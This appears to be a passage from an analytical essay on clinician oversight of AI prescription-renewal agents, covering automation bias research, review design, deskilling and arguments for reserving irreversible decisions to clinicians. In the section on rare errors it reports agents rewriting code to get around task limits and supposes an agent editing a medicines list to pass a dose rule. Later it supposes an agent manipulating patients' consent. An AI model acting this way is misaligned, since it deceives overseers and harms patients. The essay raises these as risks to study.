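| Time | Long enough to open and read the latest hospital letter | Approvals come seconds apart |
| Information | The letter and the test result, as well as the agent's summary | The reviewer has to search another screen for them |
| Skill | The clinician could handle the request without the agent | Nobody has done one from scratch for months |
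| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the prescription | The prescription goes out anyway after four hours |
| No penalty for refusing | Refusing takes little more effort than approving | Approving takes one click and refusing takes a form |

Even a small penalty for refusing, such as the form in the last row, can discourage reviewers from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. The participants were not treating patients, but a clinician with 40 requests left at six in the evening has a stronger reason than they did to avoid extra work.

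For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany. The interviewees expected agents to take over routine paperwork and give them more checking to do. They also thought that meaningful control would depend on how their employers organised the work. Most of the conditions in the table also depend on the practice, so even a conscientious doctor can't create them alone.

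### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people follow bad advice and also miss problems the machine did not flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, they planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. If the whole difference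 came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

These doctors had taken the 20-hour course, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, there was no untrained group.

Sánchez also reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the suggestions were right for the first ten scans, but they were wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced readers rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. No real product is wrong that often, so we can infer little about daily practice from the size of the drop. But a renewal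 agent that performs well for three months could build the same kind of trust.

Reviewers may find it harder to catch problems that the agent has missed. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS readers examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The equivalent error in renewals would be an agent leaving a patient's mention of breathlessness out of its summary.

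Some results look more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though the resulting errors seemed larger.

However, the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for only the cases where harm was possible, meaning the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. Harm was possible in 48 decisions, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). Those 17 were only about 2%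 of all 736 decisions, so a low overall rate doesn't show that reviewers will reliably keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that looked almost the same as other doctors' notes, so they were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But that analysis did not test what they would have done with a wrong assessment from the chatbot.

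None of these studies measured how many errors reviewers catch when errors are rare. In the experiments, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong, whereas a good renewal agent might make a serious error once in 1,000 drafts. At that rate, a clinician could approve 15 drafts a day for three months before seeing one.

### Clinicians, AI and the two together

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The two groups scored about the same, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than both. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it in a later trial on managing patients' care, but they took longer and did not necessarily outperform the model.

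Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the way doctors used the model was part of the problem. They tested 70 physicians on the same set of cases, using a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and pointed out the differences. This time the doctors improved, but doctors working with the model still did not outperform the model alone.

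| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, same cases | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 71% | 83% | About 88%, on a subset of the questions |

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available studies and also found that people with AI did not always outperform AI alone. These scores somewhat overstate the software's ability. Written cases supply the relevant facts, as exam questions do, and the grading in the first two trials gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which favors a model that writes long answers. Still, a practice can't assume that adding a clinician improves the result.

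A little algebra shows why. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a fraction e of drafts. The reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors, but also wrongly changes a fraction s of the correct drafts, for example by relying on an out-of-date letter. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review therefore reduces errors only if e × c, the share of drafts the reviewer corrects, is larger than (1 − e) × s, the share the reviewer spoils. For example, a reviewer might catch 65% of errors and spoil one correct draft in 500. If the agent gets one draft in 100 wrong, review cuts the errors in a year of 30,000 renewals from 300 to about 164. If the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer raises them from 30 to about 70.

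As the agent improves, its reviewer has to be more careful. The practice can lower s by letting reviewers send a draft back for full handling but not letting them edit the dose during review. A mistaken refusal would then usually mean a delay for the patient, which is less harmful than a wrong dose unless the tablets have already run out.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software.

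The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the fall. The patients may have differed, the season may have mattered, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found more with the software, but that gain did not clearly last.

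The two results are compatible. The Norwegian trial had only six experienced doctors, and its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. It also counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas, and it tested doctors after the software was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between procedures with and without it. Loss of skill is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured well. Neither study tested a task like reading hospital letters, which requires knowing which sentence matters.

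### Twenty seconds or two minutes

If the hypothetical practice's clinicians spend two minutes reviewing each of its 120 daily requests, review takes four hours a day in total, or half an hour per clinician. At 20 seconds per request, it takes 40 minutes, or five minutes per clinician.

In 20 seconds, a clinician can confirm the patient's name, compare the drug and dose with the last prescription, and read the date and value of a kidney test, if all of this is on one screen. Reading a 400-word hospital letter takes 100 seconds at about 240 words a minute. Working out that a letter is missing also takes longer than 20 seconds.

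In 20 seconds, a clinician can check little beyond comparisons that a fixed rule could make every time. Clinicians are needed more for their judgement about the letter, the patient's own words and whatever the record leaves out, but that judgement takes minutes.

Most of the time saved depends on quick reviews. If, as assumed earlier, the agent hands over 36 requests and prepares 84, two-minute reviews bring the day's total to 312 minutes, only 48 less than without the agent. Reviews of 20 seconds save 188 minutes. To save three hours a day, clinicians would have to spend less than 30 seconds on each review, which limits how carefully they can read.

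Experience with AI-drafted replies to patients suggests that time savings are easy to overestimate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which drafts increased the time physicians spent reading and left the time spent replying unchanged. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more to look through. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unnecessary details can give physicians more to edit. AI-drafted prescription renewals may save more time because prescriptions are shorter and more uniform than letters.

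### Designs that might improve review

A clinician who writes down an answer before seeing the agent's has something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. The results with doctors are mixed. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians decided first and still gave up correct answers. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, against 82% for those who decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the AI was usually right in that trial, doctors mostly benefited from following it, so the result doesn't show which order protects better against bad advice.

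What happens when the physician and the AI disagree may matter more. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases before seeing GPT-5.2's answer. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no difference. They got 59.6% correct, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Reminding them of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed raised the figure to 71.7%. The reminder could not help with mistakes that the physician and the AI shared, because the program moved on to the next case when they agreed.

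If clinicians decided on every renewal before seeing the agent's draft, they would spend the full six hours and the agent would be pointless. The practice could instead hide the draft for 12 randomly chosen requests a day. Clinicians would spend a total of 36 minutes on these, with each handling one or two from scratch, which should also help them keep their skill.

**Planting errors.** Researchers plant errors to measure automation bias, but none of these trials tested whether doing it routinely keeps clinicians alert. A practice could at least use planted errors to measure how well its reviewers are doing. Suppose it adds one wrong draft a week to the queue and sets the record system to block that draft from reaching the pharmacy. If reviewers catch 35 of the 50 drafts planted over 50 weeks, or 70%, the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%. Each clinician would have seen only about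 six planted errors, too few to compare one doctor with another. The practice should use the result to judge the review process, and tell staff so, because clinicians who fear a bad score may start refusing correct drafts.

Showing the evidence beside an agent's action may help reviewers catch errors, but study results are mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, explanations helped physicians find and correct a model's mistakes in written radiology cases. But *AI Consilium* describes a study in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who saw no support in the sources for a wrong AI answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when a source seemed to support the wrong answer.

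According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which could reconcile these findings. A reviewer can easily check a dated kidney result, but a paragraph on why the agent thinks a hospital meant to continue a drug is harder to check, and it would be better to show the reviewer the hospital's own sentence. The agent also should not be the only one choosing what to show, because its evidence won't include a letter it overlooked. The record system should therefore list every letter received since the last renewal.

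The strongest evidence is for sending clinicians only the doubtful cases, or giving those cases more attention. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which included 105,934 women, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, while two read every scan in the comparison group. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial supports shifting attention between cases and doesn't show that it is safe to skip any.

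For renewals, the practice could use facts in the record, rather than the agent's confidence, to choose which requests get a longer review, since the agent can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If 24 of the 120 requests involve a new hospital letter, giving clinicians five minutes to read each one properly takes two hours. Spending 20 seconds on each of the other 96 takes 32 minutes, for a total of about two and a half hours.

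*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a second opinion from other models. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI saw ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating, averaged from three models of different families, along with a note about ChatGPT's usual accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could be from 1 to 14 points. The trial tested the light and the note together, so either could have caused the improvement.

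If two checkers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% of errors get past both. But as with repeated runs of one model, a second check doesn't help with errors that both checkers tend to miss. One checker's answer can also easily influence the other's. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. The second checker should therefore not see the first one's answer.

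### When approval is a safeguard

Yang and colleagues argue that governance should become stricter as a system gains autonomy and as its errors become more serious. Under their proposal, every system would need monitoring, a human fallback and someone with the authority to suspend it. Systems that act with less supervision would also need limits on their autonomy and a way for patients to reach a human reviewer. The paper is a viewpoint, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the proposal.

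They also warn that meaningful oversight may erode as AI outputs become more numerous, complex and urgent. If the practice responds to a riskier, more autonomous agent by asking clinicians to approve every action, they will have less time to review each one. Having clinicians approve fewer actions and read those properly, while fixed rules and sampled review cover the rest, would protect the practice better.

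Approval is a safeguard when the reviewer could have found the error in the time available and a refusal would have stopped the action. The practice can test this by planting errors in the agent's drafts. If its clinicians catch most of the wrong doses but almost none of the misread letters, their approval protects patients only from wrong doses. The practice should treat the drafts based on letters as work delegated to the agent, because approval only records that a clinician consented to them.

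Clinicians have time for careful review when few cases are dangerous. Suppose that each day the agent proposes to close two requests for blood thinners. A clinician who spends ten minutes on each, reading the hospital's letter and phoning the patient if the letter is unclear, needs 20 minutes, which is half the time it would take to glance at all 120 requests.

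## The case for reserving irreversible decisions to clinicians

The hypothetical practice has time to spend ten careful minutes on each of its two daily blood-thinner requests. A separate question is whether it should require this even if the agent proves very accurate. An exclusion is a rule against delegating a class of decisions to an agent, regardless of its measured accuracy, until stated conditions are met. The agent may still read the record, collect test results and draft a recommendation, but a clinician makes the decision.

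There are four main arguments for excluding decisions that are both high-stakes and practically irreversible. They start from different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible action has a hidden cost. Someone who builds on a stretch of wild land gives up the chance to preserve it, even if they learn next year that it was worth more untouched. Leaving the land alone keeps both options open. Applied to medicine, the argument runs as follows:

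1. After an irreversible action, nobody can use what they learn to change course.
2. Before many such actions, someone could learn a fact that would change the decision, at a modest cost.
3. A clinician is the one who would learn it.
4. The decision should therefore wait for a clinician.

Suppose an operation helps 70% of the patients with a certain scan result and harms the other 30%. Score the benefit as a gain of 10 and the harm as a loss of 20. Operating on everyone now is worth

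0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Now suppose that a further test would show which patients the operation will help, and that the test and the delay together cost 1. Surgeons would then operate only on those patients, which is worth

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

Waiting is better by 5. It would remain better until the loss from waiting reached 6, which is the expected loss the test prevents (0.3 × 20). Both choices would then be worth 1.

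The result depends on the operation being irreversible. If surgeons could undo a mistaken operation, leaving the patient with a loss of only 2, operating on everyone now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, which is more than waiting. It would then make sense to act first and correct mistakes later. The practice does roughly this when it lets an agent renew metformin and reviews the renewals the next day.

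The third premise is the weak one, because nothing in the calculation requires a human. The information comes from the test, which an agent could order. If a clinician only rereads the record the agent has already read, the practice may learn nothing by waiting. The table shows how the value of waiting depends on what the practice learns.

| What happens during the wait | Value |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything new | 0 |
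| A clinician finds half of the patients the operation would harm | 3 |
| The same, but the clinician also wrongly turns away one in ten of the patients it would help | 2.3 |
| A test identifies every patient correctly | 6 |
| No wait: surgeons operate on everyone now | 1 |

Waiting for a clinician who adds nothing is worse than acting at once. But if the clinician turns nobody away wrongly, identifying just over one in six of the patients the operation would harm is enough to make waiting better.

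Clinicians can often do that because they can get facts that are not in the record. They can examine the patient, or ring the surgeon who changed a dose by telephone without recording it. If a hospital's letter is unclear about whether to stop apixaban for a week or permanently, a call to the ward may settle it. However, some health systems already use voice agents, so software may soon be able to make that call too.

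A second reply is that an agent deciding for itself when to wait has to rely on its own estimate of the risk, and it may be overconfident. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 5%. An agent that is 96% sure the operation will help would go ahead, and if the true figure is 70%, it would lose 5 points per patient by not waiting. Requiring the wait in every case prevents this mistake, but a fixed rule in the record system could enforce the wait without a clinician, for example by blocking the agent from closing any anticoagulant request until the hospital has confirmed the plan.

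The argument therefore supports gathering information before an irreversible step, but it supports reserving the decision to a clinician only where the clinician supplies that information. It also holds only if waiting does little harm, which is false for a patient with chest pain.

### Errors that no pilot can rule out

The next argument is about what a practice cannot find out in advance:

1. An agent may have faults that kill or permanently injure patients, but too rarely for a pilot to reveal them.
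2. Every practice that uses the same model has the same faults.
3. When the harm is permanent, finding the fault does nothing for the patients it has already hurt.
4. Until there is better evidence, clinicians should therefore make the decisions in which such a fault would do permanent harm.

By the rule of three, even a full year of flawless renewals at the hypothetical practice would not rule out a serious error rate of one in 10,000, and planted test cases check only for errors someone has thought of. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) give a reason to expect errors that no one has thought of. They cite cases in which AI agents changed their surroundings to reach a goal, for example by rewriting code to get around a limit on the task. A practice testing a renewal agent would probably not think to check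 whether the agent edits the medicines list so that its own prescription passes the dose rule.

The second premise concerns correlated errors, which occur together because they share a cause. Suppose 1,000 practices of this size use the same agent for a total of 30 million renewals a year, and the agent makes a fatal mistake with a drug combination that comes up once in 50,000 renewals. About 600 patients would die each year, but in a given year 55% of the practices would see no deaths and another third would see exactly one. Most of the affected practices would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

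One objection is that what matters is the total number of deaths. If the 8,000 clinicians in those practices made fatal errors at the same rate, 600 patients would also die, and their deaths would be just as bad even though each had a different cause. A shared fault even has an advantage, because the vendor can correct it everywhere at once. If the practices reported deaths to a common register, two or three similar cases would arrive each working day, and someone would probably spot the pattern within weeks. Large numbers of clinicians also sometimes make the same mistake. In the 1980s many doctors gave flecainide and similar drugs to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

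This is a good objection, but it assumes the two error rates are equal, and nobody knows whether they are. Decades of inquests, lawsuits and hospital statistics give at least a rough idea of how often doctors cause certain kinds of death, but there is no such history for a model version released last month.

A shared fault also makes the worst case much worse, even when the averages are equal. Suppose a vendor releases an update on Monday that makes the agent read "pause" as "stop" in hospital letters, and it wrongly closes one apixaban request a day at each of the 1,000 practices. By Friday evening, 5,000 patients have lost their anticoagulant or are about to. At the earlier estimate of one stroke or other clot per 500 patients over a month, about ten of them would have one if nobody noticed the error. A single doctor making the same mistake would affect a few patients in that time.

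Keeping a clinician in charge helps only if the clinician's errors differ from the agent's. A clinician who reads the hospital's letter before seeing the agent's conclusion offers some protection against a fault shared across the whole network. The protection is much weaker if the clinician approves drafts every few seconds, because automation bias makes them likely to accept the agent's errors. Vendors could also limit the damage by releasing each new version to a few practices first. That may be enough for reversible decisions, but with irreversible ones, the fault would be discovered only after patients at those first practices had suffered harm that could not be undone.

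### Someone to answer for the decision

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. People usually hold the maker or the operator of a machine responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. When a machine's behaviour comes from learning, neither may be able to, and it can seem unfair to blame either. This suggests an argument for keeping the gravest decisions with people:

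1. When a decision kills or permanently injures someone, a person should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to make a person answer for a decision only if they understood it and could have decided otherwise.
3. When an agent decides alone, nobody meets that condition.
4. A clinician should therefore make such decisions.

Clinical staff already expect to answer for what agents do. When Mache and colleagues interviewed doctors and nurses in Germany, both groups assumed they would remain responsible for tasks they handed over. One doctor said, "So I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" The nurses talked more about the practical side, expecting a harmed patient to turn to them whoever or whatever had made the decision. The interviews ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and dealt mostly with expectations, since few such agents were in use. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential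 Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist likewise expected that if a doctor trusted an AI system and the patient died by suicide, the doctor would be at fault.

Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, said that in most US states the healthcare provider is liable when a patient is harmed, whether or not AI was used (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). A clinician's sign-off can protect the vendor as well as the patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case over a patient's death in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

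In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A human operator takes the blame when a system they only partly control fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots rather than on the design of the automation.

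Elish's work raises a serious problem for the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Naming a clinician as the decision-maker doesn't give that clinician any understanding or control. If the practice allows 20 seconds to review each draft, the clinician answers for decisions that the agent has in effect made. The argument can justify reserving a decision only if the clinician also gets the time, information and authority to make it.

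#### How jurors treat a doctor who disagrees

Even a clinician with enough time may not feel free to disagree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice trials. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan, and the patient was left with permanent brain damage. When AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist. In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had detected the cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist. Both percentages were lower when AI had also missed the problem. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor after learning how often the AI was wrong.

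Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that earlier American experiments also found jurors more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. They note that court-appointed experts decide such cases instead of lay jurors in some other countries, so the American pattern may not apply there.

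These incentives favor deferring to the agent, because a doctor will rarely hear again about a correct override but may face a jury that knows the software was right after a wrong one. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-trial research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. Reserving a decision to doctors achieves little if they are afraid to overrule the agent. In the hypothetical practice, a doctor might keep a frail patient on apixaban despite several recent falls, mainly because the agent recommended it.

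The practice could have the clinician write down a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the agent's. It should also keep the agent's error rate on file, since jurors in the experiment took error rates into account. Bernstein's group found that double-checking the AI's results could also reduce the legal risk, but double-checking takes time.

#### Whether new liability rules would settle it

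The AMA's October framework would spread liability more widely by dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which set who bears the cost of a claim. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA does not think physicians should have to be the safeguard against harm from clinical AI when so much of the system's development and deployment is beyond their control. The AMA would instead assign responsibility to the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

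In November the AMA went further and called for laws that would protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance, and organisations that require staff to use a particular product to be held responsible for its errors.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, placed the responsibility on physicians. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that this gave them a new duty, and told Law360 that liability should be shared. The federation's emphasis surprised Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, who suggested that hospitals should bear some of the liability if they buy or install AI carelessly.

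Suppose a legislature adopted a simple version of shared liability. The developer would pay for injuries caused by faults in the agent, and the practice would pay for injuries caused by how it set the agent up. An injured patient could recover money without proving that any individual had been careless. The developer would have a strong reason to test its product, and insurers would charge more for agents with bad records.

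Such a rule would undermine the second premise, at least for financial liability. Employers already pay for their employees' mistakes, even though they cannot foresee everything an employee will do. It can be just as fair to make a company pay for a risk it chose to take and profits from, even if no one could have predicted the particular error.

Compensation does not give a family an explanation of the decision. If their father had a stroke, they may want to know why someone thought it right to stop his apixaban. The partners could explain why they wrote the rule, and could use the log to identify which letter the agent read, but nobody judged that stopping the drug was right for him. Some families would find that intolerable, and others would be satisfied with an honest account of the fault and proof that it was fixed. Doctors can also lose their licences over their decisions, while an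 agent faces no personal consequence. But a regulator that withdraws a faulty agent protects every patient who uses it, which is more patients than it would protect by striking off one doctor.

Good liability rules would therefore answer most of this argument, though not all of it. They do not yet exist, and in October Utah was still only considering shared liability. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control the agents and answer for them. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that American courts are increasingly finding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. Until liability is settled for medicine, clinicians who would be blamed for a wrong decision have a fair claim to make the decision themselves.

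The AMA demands that physicians keep the final say and that the law protect them from liability. These demands are in tension, but they are compatible if the protection covers only faults that a careful doctor could not have found. One example the AMA gives is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician had no means of verifying. A doctor who had the letter, the test result and ten minutes to read them has made a real decision and should be held responsible for it.

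### The patient's values

The first three arguments treat the right decision as something a sufficiently good system could find. The last one denies that for some decisions:

1. In some irreversible decisions, the right choice depends on what the patient values as well as on the medical facts.
2. Finding out what the patient values, and obtaining real consent, takes a conversation with another person.
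3. Patients therefore have a claim to a human decision-maker when they face such a choice.

The operation in the first argument illustrates the first premise. The loss of 20 was an average, and for a pianist who would lose the use of a hand, it might be 40. Operating at once would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. Another patient with the same scan might accept the risk. The surgeon could not determine which of them should have the operation from the probabilities alone, even if the estimates were perfect.

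The second premise is easier to attack because software can also ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent to tests and treatment, as Ranisch and Salloch describe. An agent can spend an hour explaining them in the patient's own language. Ordinary consent is often a hurried talk and a signature, so agents should be compared with what clinicians do on a busy day.

Ranisch and Salloch also warn that an agent pursuing a goal may carry out tasks that conflict with the patient's welfare and autonomy. If a hospital sets an agent the goal of filling the operating list, the agent might learn to describe the operation in whatever way gets the most signatures. Surgeons can have a financial interest in operating too, but patients and colleagues have had a long time to learn to watch for that kind of bias. An agent could still do much of the explaining, with a clinician checking at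 the end that the patient has understood and wants to go ahead.

#### Predicting what a silent patient would want

The hardest cases involve patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Doctors then usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, for example about staying on a ventilator. In a 2006 review of studies that compared relatives' guesses with patients' own answers, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that the guesses were right only 68% of the time.

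In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed that a statistical model could help by estimating what people similar to the patient would want. In 2024, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's messages and past treatment choices.

The case for using such a predictor is strong if it works. If it were right for 78% of patients, 100 more out of every 1,000 unconscious patients would get the treatment they would have chosen than if doctors relied on relatives. Anyone who insists on a human decision has to explain why those 100 patients should not have their wishes followed. The predictor could also spare families some of the guilt of having to guess.

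One answer is that a correct guess is not enough. Nathaniel Sharadin has compared predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people with convicting a defendant on statistics alone. Even if 80% of similar people would refuse a ventilator, that figure doesn't reflect this patient's reasons. Predicting from the patient's own words avoids part of the problem, but people don't write emails to record their wishes about end-of-life care.

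The difficulty of checking the predictor seems more important in practice. Researchers can check predictions only against the answers of people who can still say what they want, and most of those people are imagining an illness they do not have. Someone who has lived with the illness for a month may feel differently. After doctors withdraw the ventilator, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. The relative and the doctor could still treat the prediction as one piece of evidence. A daughter might know that her father changed his mind last month, after a friend recovered from a similar illness. She might also talk herself out of a correct prediction, so people using the predictor will not always do better than the predictor alone.

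#### A claim to a human being

Some people want a human to decide even when a machine would choose just as well. The AMA defends a role for physicians partly for this reason. Its August 2026 framework, developed with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, which DiMe's *Defining the Physician’s Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* describes as preserving trust through human connection, exercising and promoting clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. Only the first two have much to do with any single patient's decision, and the framework states principles without providing evidence that patients do better when a physician decides.

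The case for a human clinician is more convincing when a patient has to choose between a risky operation and a few good months at home than when a patient has chest pain. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports that John Whyte, who heads the AMA, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. But most people with chest pain want the fastest correct treatment, and many would accept it from software.

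In a JAMA opinion piece that same week, former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his coauthors argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing, and managing chronic disease. The list does not include helping a patient decide which risks are worth taking, so AI could outperform doctors at all five tasks without weakening this argument much. The piece does directly challenge the first two arguments.

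If the claim to have a clinician decide belongs to the patient, the patient can give it up. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but allows exceptions, including when they explicitly consent. By the same reasoning, a patient who would rather deal with an agent should be able to do so. The claim then supports a right to ask for a clinician, which is weaker than excluding agents from irreversible decisions.

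Reserving irreversible decisions to clinicians is easier to defend when patients can't freely choose whether to let an agent decide. An unconscious patient can't consent, and a frightened one may agree to whatever is quickest. Patients who would have to wait three more weeks to see a doctor also have little real choice.

Patients' expectations may also change. Ranisch and Salloch point out that technology has changed medical morality before, as when mechanical ventilation changed ideas about death, and that patient autonomy displaced medical paternalism only in the second half of the twentieth century. People who grow up with medical agents may not feel wronged when an agent makes a decision about their care. That would weaken the claim that patients are owed a human decision-maker, but it would not show that today's patients are mistaken to make it.

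### What better AI would change

More accurate AI would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

| Argument | Effect of a more accurate agent | What else would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | Weakens it directly | Tests or fixed rules that supply the missing facts |
| Unknown rare errors | Weakens it only as experience accumulates | Pooled reporting and gradual releases |
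| Responsibility | Little effect | Laws that assign liability to developers and deployers |
| Patient's values | Little effect on the claim to a human | Patients who freely choose an agent |

If a better agent selected patients so well that the operation harmed only 3% of them, operating at once would be worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 9.1. Waiting for the test would be worth 8.7, so it would no longer be the better choice. But the hospital would first need evidence from patients like its own that the rate was 3%.

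Better average performance does much less to address concerns about rare errors. If the 1,000 practices pooled a full year of renewals and found no fatal error, they could rule out a rate above one in 10 million. If the vendor replaced the model every month, each version would handle 2.5 million renewals, and finding no fatal error would rule out only a rate above about one in 830,000. More accurate agents will also spread to more practices, so any remaining fault will reach more patients before anyone notices it.

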